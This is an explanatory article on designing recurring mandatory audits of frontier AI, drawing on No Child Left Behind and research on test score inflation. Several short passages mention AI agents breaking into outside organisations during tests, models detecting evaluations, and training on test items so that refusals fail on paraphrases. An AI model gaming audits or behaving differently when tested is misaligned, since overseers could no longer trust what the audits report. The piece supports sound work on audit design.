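# Recurring mandatory external audits of frontier AI: test design, public reporting and sanctions

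## What an external audit of an AI system is and the choices in designing one

In an external audit of an AI system, a body outside the developer examines the developer's systems, practices or claims against stated criteria and reports its findings. Accountants have long audited company books this way, and laboratories test consumer products in much the same way. Proposals for AI audits centre on frontier developers, the companies that train AI models near the highest current level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) names four kinds of harm that an audit of such a company should cover: deliberate misuse of a model, such as in a cyberattack; harmful behaviour that the developer did not intend; theft of the model or of users' data; and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

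In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that AI agents, models that carry out long computer tasks on their own, had broken into outside organisations during tests of the agents' abilities. Audit laws for frontier developers also came that year, including laws in Illinois and California.

### Evaluation, certification and inspection

An evaluation, which is one part of an audit, is a test or set of tests that measures what an AI system can do or tends to do. Other parts of an audit check claims that testing the model can't settle. Suppose a developer claims that only twelve employees can copy the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. An auditor has to read access logs and interview staff to check this. Brundage and colleagues call checking a specific claim "verification". They also warn against "abstraction error", which is judging a whole company from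 one component in isolation. For example, a public model might pass every test while the company runs a less guarded version internally.

A certification is a formal statement that a product or an organisation meets a standard. It is close to a yes-or-no verdict, whereas an audit report can set out mixed findings with reasons and recommendations. Audits often supply the evidence for certificates, which is one reason people confuse the two. ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO, 2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, treats testing, inspection and certification as distinct activities. BSI, the British standards body, adds in *BS EN ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity assessment* that a first, second or third party may do the work. In ordinary usage these are the organisation itself, a customer and an independent outsider, so an external audit is third-party work.

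Government inspectors get their access to a company from the law, whereas external auditors get theirs from a contract with the company, even where the law requires the company to sign one. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates very large online platforms and search engines, provides for both inspections and audits. Its inspection rules, which appear in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, let officials use their powers once they produce a written authorisation stating the subject, the purpose and the penalties. Private organisations carry out the audits, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), in the text on Eurlexa, defines an auditing organisation as one "that the audited provider has contracted".

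Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors for most of the work. They argue that private bodies can pay higher salaries and grow faster than a government agency, and that spreading the authority makes politically motivated investigations less likely. The worry is that a private auditor depends on whoever hires it.

### What "recurring" and "mandatory" add

Outside testers who want access to more than the public product have mostly relied on the developer's goodwill. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that developers typically granted this access through individual contracts whose terms were rarely public, and had substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results.

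Repeating an audit keeps its findings current. Developers change their models and the software around them, and users change their habits, so a conclusion that was correct at the time of the audit can mislead within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues would therefore attach conditions to every finding and let it expire when they no longer hold. They would schedule deep reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, add a review after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for the parts that change quickly. Regular audits also let outsiders compare results from year to year. However, audited companies learn what to expect when they face the same kind of test every year.

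Mandatory audits include developers that would not volunteer for one. Under a voluntary scheme, a careful developer pays for an audit while a careless competitor makes similar claims for less money, and the public stays exposed to the weakest company in the industry. Making audits mandatory can also give their findings some force. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them to improve safety. But a mandatory audit with penalties is a high-stakes test, meaning a test whose result brings rewards or penalties for those tested or for those responsible for them. This gives the developer a reason to pursue a good result for its own sake, and Apollo Research lists "overfitting to audits" among the limits of auditing.

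### Five design choices

Any audit scheme has to settle what to test. For AI, Apollo Research distinguishes between the model's abilities and behaviour, the design of its training, the plan for releasing it, the company's security and the company's internal governance. A scheme also has to settle how deep the audit goes. An auditor may only be able to send queries to the model, or may also see its weights, training data and internal records. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four assurance levels, based on how much confidence an audit can support given its scope, its methods and the auditor's access. Level 1 matches the best practice at the time they wrote. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and they consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

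Designing an audit also involves deciding what to publish. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and publish a summary or redacted version. Similarly, under the text of the Digital Services Act in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a version without confidential information accompanies the audit report where publication requires it. There is good reason to withhold some details, such as those of a weapons test, which could help someone build the weapon. But publishing too little can hide a weakness. A model that scores 99 per cent in nine risk areas and 59 per cent in a tenth averages 95 per cent. Disaggregated reporting, which means publishing results separately for each group, risk area or condition, would show the low score.

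A bad result may lead to nothing beyond embarrassment, or it may bring a sanction, from a required plan of repair to a fine or a halt. Some schemes attach the sanction to a cut score, the score that separates passing from failing. This concentrates the incentive to improve near the cut score, because a small rise greatly benefits a party just below it but does nothing for one well above it. Sanctions also affect how candid companies are. Brundage and colleagues discuss lighter penalties for companies that find a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and correct it, so that looking for problems does not put them at a disadvantage.

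Somebody must also select and pay the auditor. If the audited company does both, the auditor has a commercial reason to please it. To reduce this problem while keeping the arrangement, Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before staff move between the auditor and the company. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. For example, a regulator could assign the auditor and pay the fee from a common fund.

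The remaining choice is how much the tested party knows about the test in advance. An examiner can publish the questions, publish only the topics, or use held-out items, which the tested party has not seen. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2018) recommends secrecy, random selection and choosing the measure after the event as ways to limit manipulation. He also warns that secrecy weakens trust and the sense of fairness, and makes it harder for people to work towards what the examiner expects. With AI, secrecy may not be enough, since a model may be able to tell that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness.

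### A test is a sample

Advance knowledge of a test matters because almost every test samples a larger domain. Suppose a teacher wants to know how many of 1,000 words a pupil can spell. The teacher picks 40 at random, the pupil spells 32 correctly, and the teacher infers that the pupil knows about 80 per cent of the list. For a share p correct on n random items, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(p(1 − p)/n), here about 6 percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 67 and 93 per cent. If the pupil had taken the 40 words home the night before and learned the eight they didn't know, they would have scored 40 out of 40. Their test score would have risen by 20 percentage points, but their knowledge of the full list by less than one, and the teacher could no longer infer anything from the score about the other 960 words.

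Suppose a tester sends an AI model 100 requests for help in making a weapon, and the model refuses them all. If the requests were a random sample of those that real users make, the model's rate of compliance would probably be below 3 per cent. Among a million such requests, that could still mean up to 30,000 answers. If the developer has trained the model on those same 100 wordings, the bound no longer holds, because the model may refuse them but comply with a paraphrase or translation. The teacher could sample from a complete spelling list, but nobody has a list of everything a user might ask an AI model. Testers therefore have to rely on judgement to claim that their sample is representative, even when the developer has not trained on it.

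The pupil who memorises 40 words is practising narrow optimisation, meaning real improvement limited to the content or format that the examiner tests. Gaming means raising a measured result in ways that do not improve, or that harm, what the measure stands for, as when a teacher corrects the answer sheets after the pupils have left. An examiner can look for the effects of both with a check test, a second test of the same subject that carries no stakes or that the tested party does not know about. Score inflation is the part of a gain on the high-stakes test that does not appear on the check test.

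### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Two much-quoted laws describe what happens to an indicator under pressure. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of public programmes, presented a version of his at a conference in Hungary in 1974 and published it in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976). He wrote that the more a quantitative social indicator counts in social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the indicator itself, and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In the reprinted text, Campbell (2011) speaks of "laws" in the plural and describes his evidence as "predominantly anecdotal", though he takes it seriously.

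One of his cases, from the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, shows both effects. Some American police departments came under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could then earn a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, including, Skolnick believed, some that he had not committed. This raised the clearance rate but made justice worse. In another case, a school programme in Texarkana paid contractors according to pupils' gains on an achievement test, and the contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test. When an outside evaluator uncovered this, they replied that the agreed goal had been to raise scores on that one test.

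At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it in order to control something (as cited by Takeda and Ueda from his 1975 paper). Central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply, each choosing the measure that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the failure looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. In a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the remark a "throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. He adds, in a point that bears directly on audits, that authorities that have set a target want to show success and may hold back when they notice the regulated party manipulating the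 outcome.

Goodhart's claim is narrower because it covers only the link between an indicator and an outcome, not whether the underlying activity suffers. A Goodhart failure would be a refusal score that no longer tracks how dangerous a model is. A Campbell failure would include a developer moving its safety staff from untested dangers to tested ones, so that the model becomes less safe as its score improves. Manheim notes that a measure can also weaken without manipulation. Height correlates with skill at basketball, but among the very tallest people, the best players are unlikely to be the tallest. The same problem arises whenever someone selects on extreme values of an imperfect measure.

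Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, in *Goodhart’s Law*, trace the best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose 1997 paper on audit in British universities is now online as *‘Improving ratings’* (2009). This version lacks Goodhart's qualifier "will tend to", and it has encouraged the idea that targets always fail. Goodhart can hardly have believed that, since he advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, the start of modern inflation targeting, as the newsletter essay *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* points out.

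Campbell's readers disagree more sharply. Diane Ravitch, a historian of education, uses Campbell's law to explain why high-stakes testing promotes cheating and a narrower curriculum. His text supports her on tests that become the goal of teaching, but he also wrote that achievement tests may well be valuable indicators where teachers aim at general competence, and he wanted more evaluation of public programmes. He proposed studying how people had uncovered corrupted indicators and building those safeguards into institutions, with outside evaluators as one model. He also favoured using several imperfect indicators together, though he acknowledged that another scholar doubted this would help. He urged evaluators to judge policies rather than individual people, because people whose careers are at stake will sabotage the measurement. That advice is hard to apply to AI audits, because an audit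 of a company judges the party that holds the evidence.

### Effect sizes

Studies of testing often report gains as effect sizes, because 12 points mean one thing on a test marked out of 50 and another on a test marked out of 800. The usual effect size divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average:

effect size = (average A − average B) / standard deviation

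On a test with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, a rise of 20 points is an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a rise of that size moves a pupil from the middle to above about 58 per cent of the others. A rise of 0.5 standard deviations moves the same pupil above 69 per cent, and a rise of 1.0 above 84 per cent. Measuring gains in standard deviations lets a researcher compare the gain on a high-stakes test with the gain on a check test that has a different scale. The size of the effect depends on whose scores are used to calculate the standard deviation. School averages vary less than individual pupils' scores, so if the school averages in this example had a standard deviation of 40, the same 20 points would be an effect of 0.5.

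## No Child Left Behind: yearly tests, subgroup reporting and escalating sanctions

In January 2002 President George W. Bush signed the No Child Left Behind Act, which made yearly testing, published results and escalating sanctions a condition of federal aid to schools. The law governed more than 90,000 public schools for over a decade, so its measured effects go back much further than those of any AI audit scheme. It replaced a looser 1994 law. Under that law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Adequate Yearly Progress (AYP)* (2009), most states judged schools on all pupils combined, set no date for reaching the goal, and covered only schools that received Title I money, the federal aid for disadvantaged pupils. By 2002 the number of schools that states had identified as repeatedly failing ranged from none in Arkansas and Wyoming to 1,513 in Michigan.

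### What schools had to test and reach

The statute (United States Code, *State plans*, 2011) required states to test every pupil in reading and maths in each of grades 3 to 8 (roughly ages 8 to 14) and at least once in grades 10 to 12. Science tests followed in 2007–08, but the yearly targets covered only reading and maths. Each state wrote its own tests and set its own cut scores for the basic, proficient and advanced levels. A school's result in a subject was the percentage of its pupils who scored proficient or better.

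To make "adequate yearly progress", a school had to reach the state's target percentage for all its pupils together and for each of several groups: pupils from low-income families, pupils from each major racial and ethnic group, pupils with disabilities, and pupils still learning English. The target was the same for every group. It started from the results of 2001–02 and had to rise in equal steps to 100 per cent by 2014.

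A group that missed the target could still pass under a "safe harbor" provision if the share of its students below proficient fell by at least a tenth in one year and the group progressed on another indicator, such as attendance. In an example from the Congressional Research Service, the target is 65 per cent proficient, and 30 per cent of a group were proficient the year before. The 70 per cent below proficient must shrink by 7 points, so the group needs 37 per cent proficient to pass.

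At least 95 per cent of each group had to sit the test, which made it harder for a school to keep weak pupils at home. States could disregard groups too small to give reliable results, and each set its own minimum size. A school had to meet every requirement, and a good result on one could not make up for missing another. A school with nine groups large enough to count had to meet a score requirement and a participation requirement for each group in each of two subjects, which made 36 requirements, plus one for the additional indicator.

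### The ladder of sanctions

Missing a single target in a single year brought a public label. Further misses moved a school that received Title I money up a ladder:

| Years missed | Stage | What the school district had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | School improvement | Write an improvement plan and offer pupils a transfer to another public school |
| 3 | School improvement, second year | Also offer free tutoring to pupils from low-income families |
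| 4 | Corrective action | Take a stronger step, such as a new curriculum or replacing some staff |
| 5 | Restructuring, planning year | Plan a change in how the school is run |
| 6 | Restructuring | Carry out the plan |

A school was freed from the sanctions after two successful years in a row. To restructure a school, the district could reopen it as a charter school (publicly funded but independently managed), replace most of the staff, hire a private manager or hand the school to the state. It could also choose "any other major restructuring", which allowed much milder changes. Schools without Title I money could receive the label but faced none of the federal sanctions.

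The GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *No Child Left Behind Act* (2007) that by 2006–07 about 4,500 of the 54,000 Title I schools had missed their targets for four or more years. More schools were at the earlier stages of sanctions. In 2007–08, 35 per cent of all public schools missed at least one target, up from 27 per cent two years earlier.

### What happened to achievement

Teachers could prepare pupils for the states' own tests, so researchers checked state results against the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils in every state. NAEP can serve as a check because it covers a broad range of skills, uses the same scale across states and years, and carries no rewards or penalties for schools. The law required states that took Title I money to take part in NAEP's reading and maths tests.

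Dee and Jacob (2010), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, the manuscript of an article published in 2011, used NAEP to separate the law's effect from everything else that changed after 2002. About half the states had already introduced similar systems in the 1990s, so the law changed little for them. The researchers projected each state's earlier trend forward, measured how far later scores departed from it, and compared the departures in states new to sanctions with those in states that already had them. In the simplest version of their model:

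effect by 2007 = immediate extra shift + 5 × extra growth per year

Dee and Jacob's preferred analysis also accounts for how long each state had gone without sanctions. In that analysis, the law raised fourth-grade maths scores by 7.2 NAEP points, or 0.23 standard deviations, more in a state with no earlier system than in one that had started in 1997. The estimate for eighth-grade maths was 0.10 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance, although Hispanic and low-income pupils gained more. They found no reliable effect on fourth-grade reading. Reading scores had moved unevenly before the law, so a projected trend is a poor guide to what would have happened without it.

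The maths gain is the best evidence that the law improved pupils' learning, since schools had no reason to coach them for NAEP. The gain also extended across topics, ranging from 0.26 standard deviations in algebra and number work to about 0.16 in geometry and measurement. The differences between topics could reflect narrow optimisation, though Dee and Jacob suggest that some topics may be easier to teach.

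Critics feared that other subjects would suffer. In a 2006 survey by the Center on Education Policy, an education research organisation, 71 per cent of school districts said they had cut elementary-school time in at least one subject to make room for reading and maths. But NAEP science scores did not fall measurably, and Dee and Jacob could rule out a loss of more than about 0.1 standard deviations. The science scores don't show whether learning in history, art or music suffered.

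The control group, states with older systems, also had to obey the new law, so the method understates the effect if the law pushed those states to improve. It could also overstate the effect if something else changed in the newly regulated states at the same time. Dee and Jacob checked poverty, household income and preschool attendance, among other things, and found no change large enough to explain the maths gain.

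### Which sanctions worked

A national estimate can't show which rung of the ladder mattered. Comparing sanctioned schools with all others doesn't help either, because the sanctioned schools had lower scores to begin with. Regression discontinuity, a method for studying rules with a sharp threshold, gets round this by comparing cases just on either side. If the target is 65 per cent, a school at 64.5 per cent fails and one at 65.5 per cent passes. The two schools are nearly alike, and luck may have decided which one passed, so a gap between their later results probably comes from the sanction. In practice the researcher fits a line to the later results on each side of the threshold and measures the gap where the lines meet it:

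effect = expected result just below the threshold − expected result just above it

The method fails if schools can control their results precisely enough to land just above the threshold and avoid the sanction. Its estimates apply only to schools near the threshold, and a sanction that helps a school just below it may do nothing for a school far below.

*The Impact of No Child Left Behind's Accountability Sanctions on School Performance* (2014), by Thomas Ahn and Jacob Vigdor, examines the sanctions in North Carolina. Restructuring, the final sanction, had the strongest positive effect, which Ahn and Vigdor linked to changes in leadership and management. However, relatively few schools reached that stage, so this estimate rests on the fewest cases. They found some sign of improvement when schools first became subject to sanctions, but no significant effect from the sanctions in between. The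 pattern suggests that offering transfers and tutoring did little for the schools that had to offer them. *Were All Those Standardized Tests for Nothing?*, an earlier policy paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reviews the same sanctions using the North Carolina data.

Schools in Wisconsin seem to have responded to even one failure, before any sanction applied. Chakrabarti, in *Incentives and Responses under No Child Left Behind*, compared schools that had narrowly failed once with schools that had narrowly passed. The failing schools later improved in reading, which counted towards the targets, and in language arts, which carried low stakes. News of failures also reached the public. In North Carolina, Holbein (2013), in *When Schools Fail*, estimated that turnout in the next school board election was 2.5 percentage points higher around schools that had narrowly failed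 than around those that had narrowly passed.

### Pupils near the pass mark

Because the law counted only how many pupils were proficient, schools had the most to gain from raising the scores of pupils just below the cut score, whom teachers called "bubble kids". A school gained nothing when a very weak pupil improved but stayed below the cut score.

In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied Chicago, where the school district introduced a similar system in 1996, before the federal one in 2002. They compared pupils' scores after each reform with those of earlier pupils at the same level. Both times, reading and maths scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the least advantaged, and the evidence for the strongest pupils was mixed. Their slides on the study quote a press account: "We were told to cross off the kids who would never pass."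 The pattern of gains also shifted with the strictness of the pass mark, which differed between grades and reforms. Neal and Schanzenbach concluded that the choice of pass mark affects how teachers divide their time among pupils.

Other studies disagree about how far this went. Dee and Jacob found larger maths gains at the 10th percentile than at the 90th, even though state cut scores in fourth-grade maths were well above the 10th percentile. If the weakest pupils gained the most, schools across the country cannot have abandoned them in maths. Chakrabarti found that Wisconsin schools focused on pupils near the cut score, but not at the expense of the lowest and highest scorers. John Krieg's study of Washington State, which Dee and Jacob summarise, did find losses among both the lowest and highest scorers in schools at risk of sanctions.

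Where each state set its pass mark may explain part of the difference. A pupil who could reach the standard within a year in one state might have been too far below it in another. Chicago also had many pupils far below the standard. A growth measure, which gives credit for each pupil's yearly progress, weakens the incentive to give up on such pupils. The federal Department of Education began a trial of growth measures in 2005 and eventually approved 15 states to use them, but it kept the goal of full proficiency by 2014.

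### States that set their own pass marks

The law set a national deadline for proficiency but let each state define proficiency. A state that wanted fewer failing schools could improve its teaching, which is slow and expensive, or lower the score required for proficiency. Colorado counted pupils at its "partially proficient" level as proficient for federal purposes, and Louisiana did the same with its "basic" level. Both states argued that their standards were already high by national comparison.

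NAEP made it possible to check such claims. If 80 per cent of a state's pupils pass its own test, the NAEP equivalent of the state's cut score is the score that 80 per cent of its pupils reach or exceed on NAEP. Statisticians can then compare the equivalents across states. Federal statisticians found that only Massachusetts had a fourth-grade maths standard above NAEP's proficient level. That level is demanding, so a lower state standard isn't necessarily lax. The differences between states are harder to defend, because a child rated proficient in one state could fail in another with the same skills.

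Dee and Jacob used these equivalents to check whether states had lowered their standards. States that were new to sanctions lowered their fourth-grade maths cut scores by an estimated 8 to 10 NAEP points between 2003 and 2007, while states with older systems did not. The estimate is imprecise because equivalents were available for only some states, and the drop could be due to chance. But a drop of that size would be larger than the 7-point gain in achievement they attribute to the law.

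A strict pass mark could also make good schools look bad. In 2007–08, 63 per cent of Massachusetts schools missed a target, compared with 7 per cent in Oklahoma, although Massachusetts pupils had some of the highest NAEP scores in the country. The published results could easily have misled readers about which state had the better schools. An AI law that lets developers set their own pass marks would risk the same confusion, and AI has no equivalent of NAEP to reveal it.

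States could also delay much of the required improvement. The statute required targets to rise in equal steps but allowed up to three years between them. Indiana and Ohio scheduled increases for 2004, 2007 and 2010 and then one in each of the next three years, which tripled the required pace after 2010. The Congressional Research Service suggests that such states may have been waiting for Congress to change the law before the faster increases began.

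### Results by group

Reporting results separately for each group revealed failures that the overall averages had hidden. Of the schools that missed a target in 2005–06, 44 per cent had met the reading and maths targets for their pupils as a whole but missed them for at least one group. Among schools with enough pupils in a group for its results to count, 43 per cent missed a reading or maths target for pupils with disabilities, 30 per cent for English learners and 25 per cent for African-American pupils, compared with 3 per cent for white pupils. Under the 1994 law, most states would have passed a school whose English learners did badly, as long as its other pupils did well enough.

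Small groups give noisy results. Even if a school teaches equally well every year, some years' pupils will be stronger than others'. With a true proficiency rate of 65 per cent, the standard error is about 9 percentage points for a group of 30 pupils, so ordinary chance variation can decide whether the group passes. For 100 pupils it is about 5 points. An auditor who gives an AI model only 30 tasks in one risk area faces the same uncertainty as a school with a group of 30 pupils.

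Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger had measured the problem in whole schools just as the law came into force. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures* (2002), they looked at elementary schools with 68 pupils in a grade, a typical size. The margin of error around such a school's average score stretched from about the 25th to the 75th percentile of schools of that size. One year's results were therefore barely enough to distinguish a fairly good school from a fairly poor one. Results for a subgroup within the school would be even less precise, because they come from fewer pupils.

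Kane and Staiger also warned that separate targets penalise diverse schools. Suppose every group in a school has a 95 per cent chance of passing each test, and the results are independent. A school with one group has to pass two tests, reading and maths, and would pass both about 90 per cent of the time. A school with five groups has to pass ten, and would pass them all only about 60 per cent of the time. The true penalty is smaller, because one child may count in several groups and so real results are not independent. But schools still face it for having a mixed intake, whatever the quality of their teaching. In California, which already had a subgroup rule for its school awards, small mixed schools won less often than small uniform ones, although their overall scores had improved at least as much.

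States had two main ways to limit the noise, and both could hide real failures. One was to raise the minimum group size. If a state set it at 50, a school with 45 English learners had no separate target for them, however badly they did. The other was to allow a margin of error around the target. With a target of 65 per cent and a margin set at the 95 per cent confidence level, a group of 30 could pass with 15 proficient pupils instead of 20. The Congressional Research Service reports that states repeatedly asked for larger minimum group sizes and wider use of these margins, and that nearly all the changes they proposed would reduce the number of failing schools. The law also allowed states to average results over two or three years, which reduces chance variation without excluding anyone but takes longer to show a decline.

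Pupils left the English learner group once they became fluent, so their scores no longer counted in its results, and new beginners took their place. A target of 100 per cent made little sense for this group. The Department of Education later let schools keep counting former English learners in the group for up to two years.

### Pupils who disappear from the results

A school can raise its pass rate without improving its teaching by changing who sits the test. David Figlio and Lawrence Getzler documented this in *Accountability, Ability and Disability* (2002), which followed individual pupils in six large Florida counties before and after the state introduced its own school testing system. Florida left some pupils with disabilities out of its school ratings. After the tests began, schools became more likely to reclassify low-income and previously low-scoring pupils into the exempt categories.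 The change was greatest in high-poverty schools, which were at most risk of a bad rating.

The federal law made this kind of gaming harder. A school that reclassified a pupil as disabled still had to count the pupil in its overall result, and also in the disability group if that group was large enough. The 95 per cent rule limited how much a school could gain from absences, and in 2005–06, 4 per cent of the schools that failed did so only because too few pupils took the tests. A small gain was still possible. If 60 of a school's 100 pupils can pass and its five weakest stay at home, the pass rate rises from 60 to 63 per cent. Pupils who arrived partway through the year didn't count towards the school's result, so a school under pressure had less reason to attend to children whose families moved often.

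The law also relied on schools' own reports for some measures, such as the records of violence that states had to use to identify "persistently dangerous" schools. Frederick Hess, an education policy researcher, writes in Education Next's *Education Reforms Should Obey Campbell’s Law* that reported incidents then fell almost to zero in hundreds of districts because many schools stopped reporting them. He gives no source for the figure, but schools clearly had an incentive to underreport. A school can improve its incident count by recording nothing, unlike its test scores, which require someone to produce answers.

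### Waivers and the law of 2015

As the 2014 deadline for full proficiency approached, widespread failure looked increasingly likely. In 2009 the Congressional Research Service judged it unlikely that any state would reach the goal without substantially weaker standards or generous statistical allowances. Arne Duncan, President Obama's education secretary, warned Congress in 2011 that 82 per cent of schools might miss their targets that year. About half did, which was still far too many for sanctions meant for the worst schools. The law was also overdue for renewal, and Congress couldn't agree on a replacement.

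The administration therefore began to offer waivers in 2011, and more than 40 states eventually received one. A state with a waiver could drop the 2014 deadline and concentrate on its weakest schools and those with the largest gaps between groups. In return, it had to adopt demanding standards to prepare pupils for college and work, and use pupils' progress to evaluate teachers. The waivers removed an impossible target but raised the stakes for individual teachers, contrary to Campbell's advice to judge policies instead of people.

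The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 kept the testing schedule and the separate publication of results for each group. It also kept the 95 per cent participation requirement but let states decide what happened when a school missed it. The Act dropped adequate yearly progress, the deadline for full proficiency and the escalating federal sanctions. States had to identify the lowest-scoring 5 per cent of Title I schools, high schools where a third or more of pupils failed to graduate, and schools where a particular group did consistently badly, but states and districts chose the remedies. School ratings had to include at least one measure beyond test scores and graduation, and many states chose chronic absence.

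Identifying the lowest 5 per cent of schools keeps the number manageable, but a relative rule always labels some schools as failing, even when every school has improved. It can also miss a poor school when others are worse.

### How defenders and critics read the record

Daniel Koretz, a testing expert at Harvard, makes one of the best-known cases against the law in his book *The Testing Charade*. According to a sympathetic review in The New Republic, he argues that preparing pupils for particular tests inflated scores, that some schools excluded weak pupils or cheated, and that practice tests displaced lessons in other subjects. Koretz would keep standardised tests but use them for diagnosis, without rewards or penalties, alongside teachers' own tests and other measures of pupils' work. The reviewer goes further and says test-based accountability has clearly failed, which is hard to reconcile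 with the maths gains on NAEP. Koretz can still be right that state scores were inflated, because pupils can make real gains on one test while their gains on another are exaggerated.

Defenders point to those gains, especially among disadvantaged children. Defenders of the deadline also ask what lower goal would have been acceptable, and for which children. A companion paper, *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (Dee and Jacob, 2010), found that the improvement in maths was concentrated among younger pupils, particularly disadvantaged ones. But Dee and Jacob considered the results mixed, because reading achievement barely changed and the maths gains did little to close the gaps between groups.

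The NAEP results published in January 2025 revived the argument. The average eighth-grade maths score had fallen from 285 in 2013 to 274 in 2024, and the weakest pupils had lost the most. Some defenders of the law blame the retreat from federal sanctions, since the decline began soon after the first waivers and before the pandemic. But smartphones spread among children over the same years, and American adults, whom no school law affected, also did worse in the OECD's 2023 literacy survey than in 2017. Nobody has yet isolated the effect of weaker sanctions the way Dee and Jacob isolated the effect of introducing them.

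## Test score gains that did not carry over: Kentucky, Texas, Chicago and New York

Pupils' maths scores on NAEP, the federal test used as a check on state results, rose under No Child Left Behind, but gains on the states' own tests could be much larger than any real improvement. Researchers had begun measuring this exaggeration before the law passed, in districts and states that already tied rewards and penalties to test scores.

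### How to measure score inflation

The usual method compares two gains over the same period, both in standard deviations:

score inflation = gain on the high-stakes test − gain on the check test

If a state's average rises by 0.40 standard deviations on its own test and by 0.10 on the check test, the inflation is 0.30, or three quarters of the reported gain.

The difference means inflation only under four conditions. Both tests must cover broadly the same subject. If one is mostly arithmetic and the other mostly word problems, their scores can diverge because schools taught more arithmetic, even if nobody coached pupils for the test. The same kinds of pupils must sit both tests, and schools must not start excluding weak pupils from one of them. Both standard deviations must measure the same thing, such as the spread of individual pupils' scores. Neither test can be so easy that many pupils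 already score near full marks.

Pupils also may not try hard on a check test that has no consequences. If they try equally little every year, all the scores are lower but the gain is unchanged. A change in effort between years would distort the comparison.

Two tests that agreed closely in the past may stop agreeing once one of them carries stakes. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026), from a handbook for testing specialists, endorses earlier work by Daniel Koretz and Laura Hamilton showing that evidence of a test's validity under low stakes is not enough to support its use for accountability.

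### A district that changed its test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-graders in a large, poor urban district that had replaced one commercial multiple-choice test with another after 1986. In 1990 they gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools. Teachers no longer prepared pupils for it, so it could serve as a check test.

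The district reported scores in grade equivalents, on which 4.2 is the typical score of a pupil two months into fourth grade. In maths, the median school scored 4.25 in the old test's final year. The median fell to 3.7 when the district introduced a new test, then rose to about 4.3 by 1990. The recovery the public saw did not appear on the old test, on which the median school scored only 3.8 in 1990, four months below its 1986 result. Adjusted for the age of the old test's national norms, the gap between the two tests in 1990 was about six months.

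Pupils making less effort for the researchers is unlikely to explain a gap of six months. The team gave a separate sample a parallel form of the new test, with different questions in the same style and no consequences, and scores were within one month of the official results in every subject. Extra practice could still have hidden a small loss of effort.

The pupils did well on questions they had never seen, as long as those questions followed the familiar pattern, so held-out questions of the same kind would not have revealed most of the inflation. Koretz and colleagues also wrote a test that covered the same content with different kinds of question, including open-ended ones, and used two other districts to adjust for its greater difficulty. On that test, pupils scored seven months lower in maths and three months lower in reading.

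Schools also varied widely around the average. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower in maths on the old test than on the new one, and one scored more than three years lower. In reading, the median school did about equally well on both tests in 1990, although its score on the old test had fallen by four months since 1986.

These were preliminary results from one grade in one district, reported in months of schooling rather than standard deviations. Richard Phelps, a defender of standardised testing, objects in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that the evidence for score inflation is thin and that this study names neither the district nor the tests. The researchers had promised confidentiality because taking part was politically risky, and another district withdrew weeks before testing for fear of being identified. But the confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking whether the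 two tests were comparable.

### Kentucky and Texas

In the 1990s Kentucky introduced a new state test, KIRIS, and rewarded or sanctioned schools based on their results. *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) reported gains in every subject in elementary, middle and high schools. *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1998), a study for RAND, examined whether such gains reflected real learning. Later researchers cite it as evidence that gains on KIRIS were substantially larger than those on NAEP.

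In a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Kentucky teachers attributed their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. Education Week (1998) obtained a draft report to state lawmakers with recommendations that would have delayed teachers' bonuses by at least two years.

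Some of Kentucky's progress did appear on NAEP, where the state's fourth-grade reading score rose between 1994 and 1998. Critics suspected that schools had kept more pupils with disabilities out of the federal test. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher used state results for similar pupils to estimate how the excluded children would have scored, and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported.

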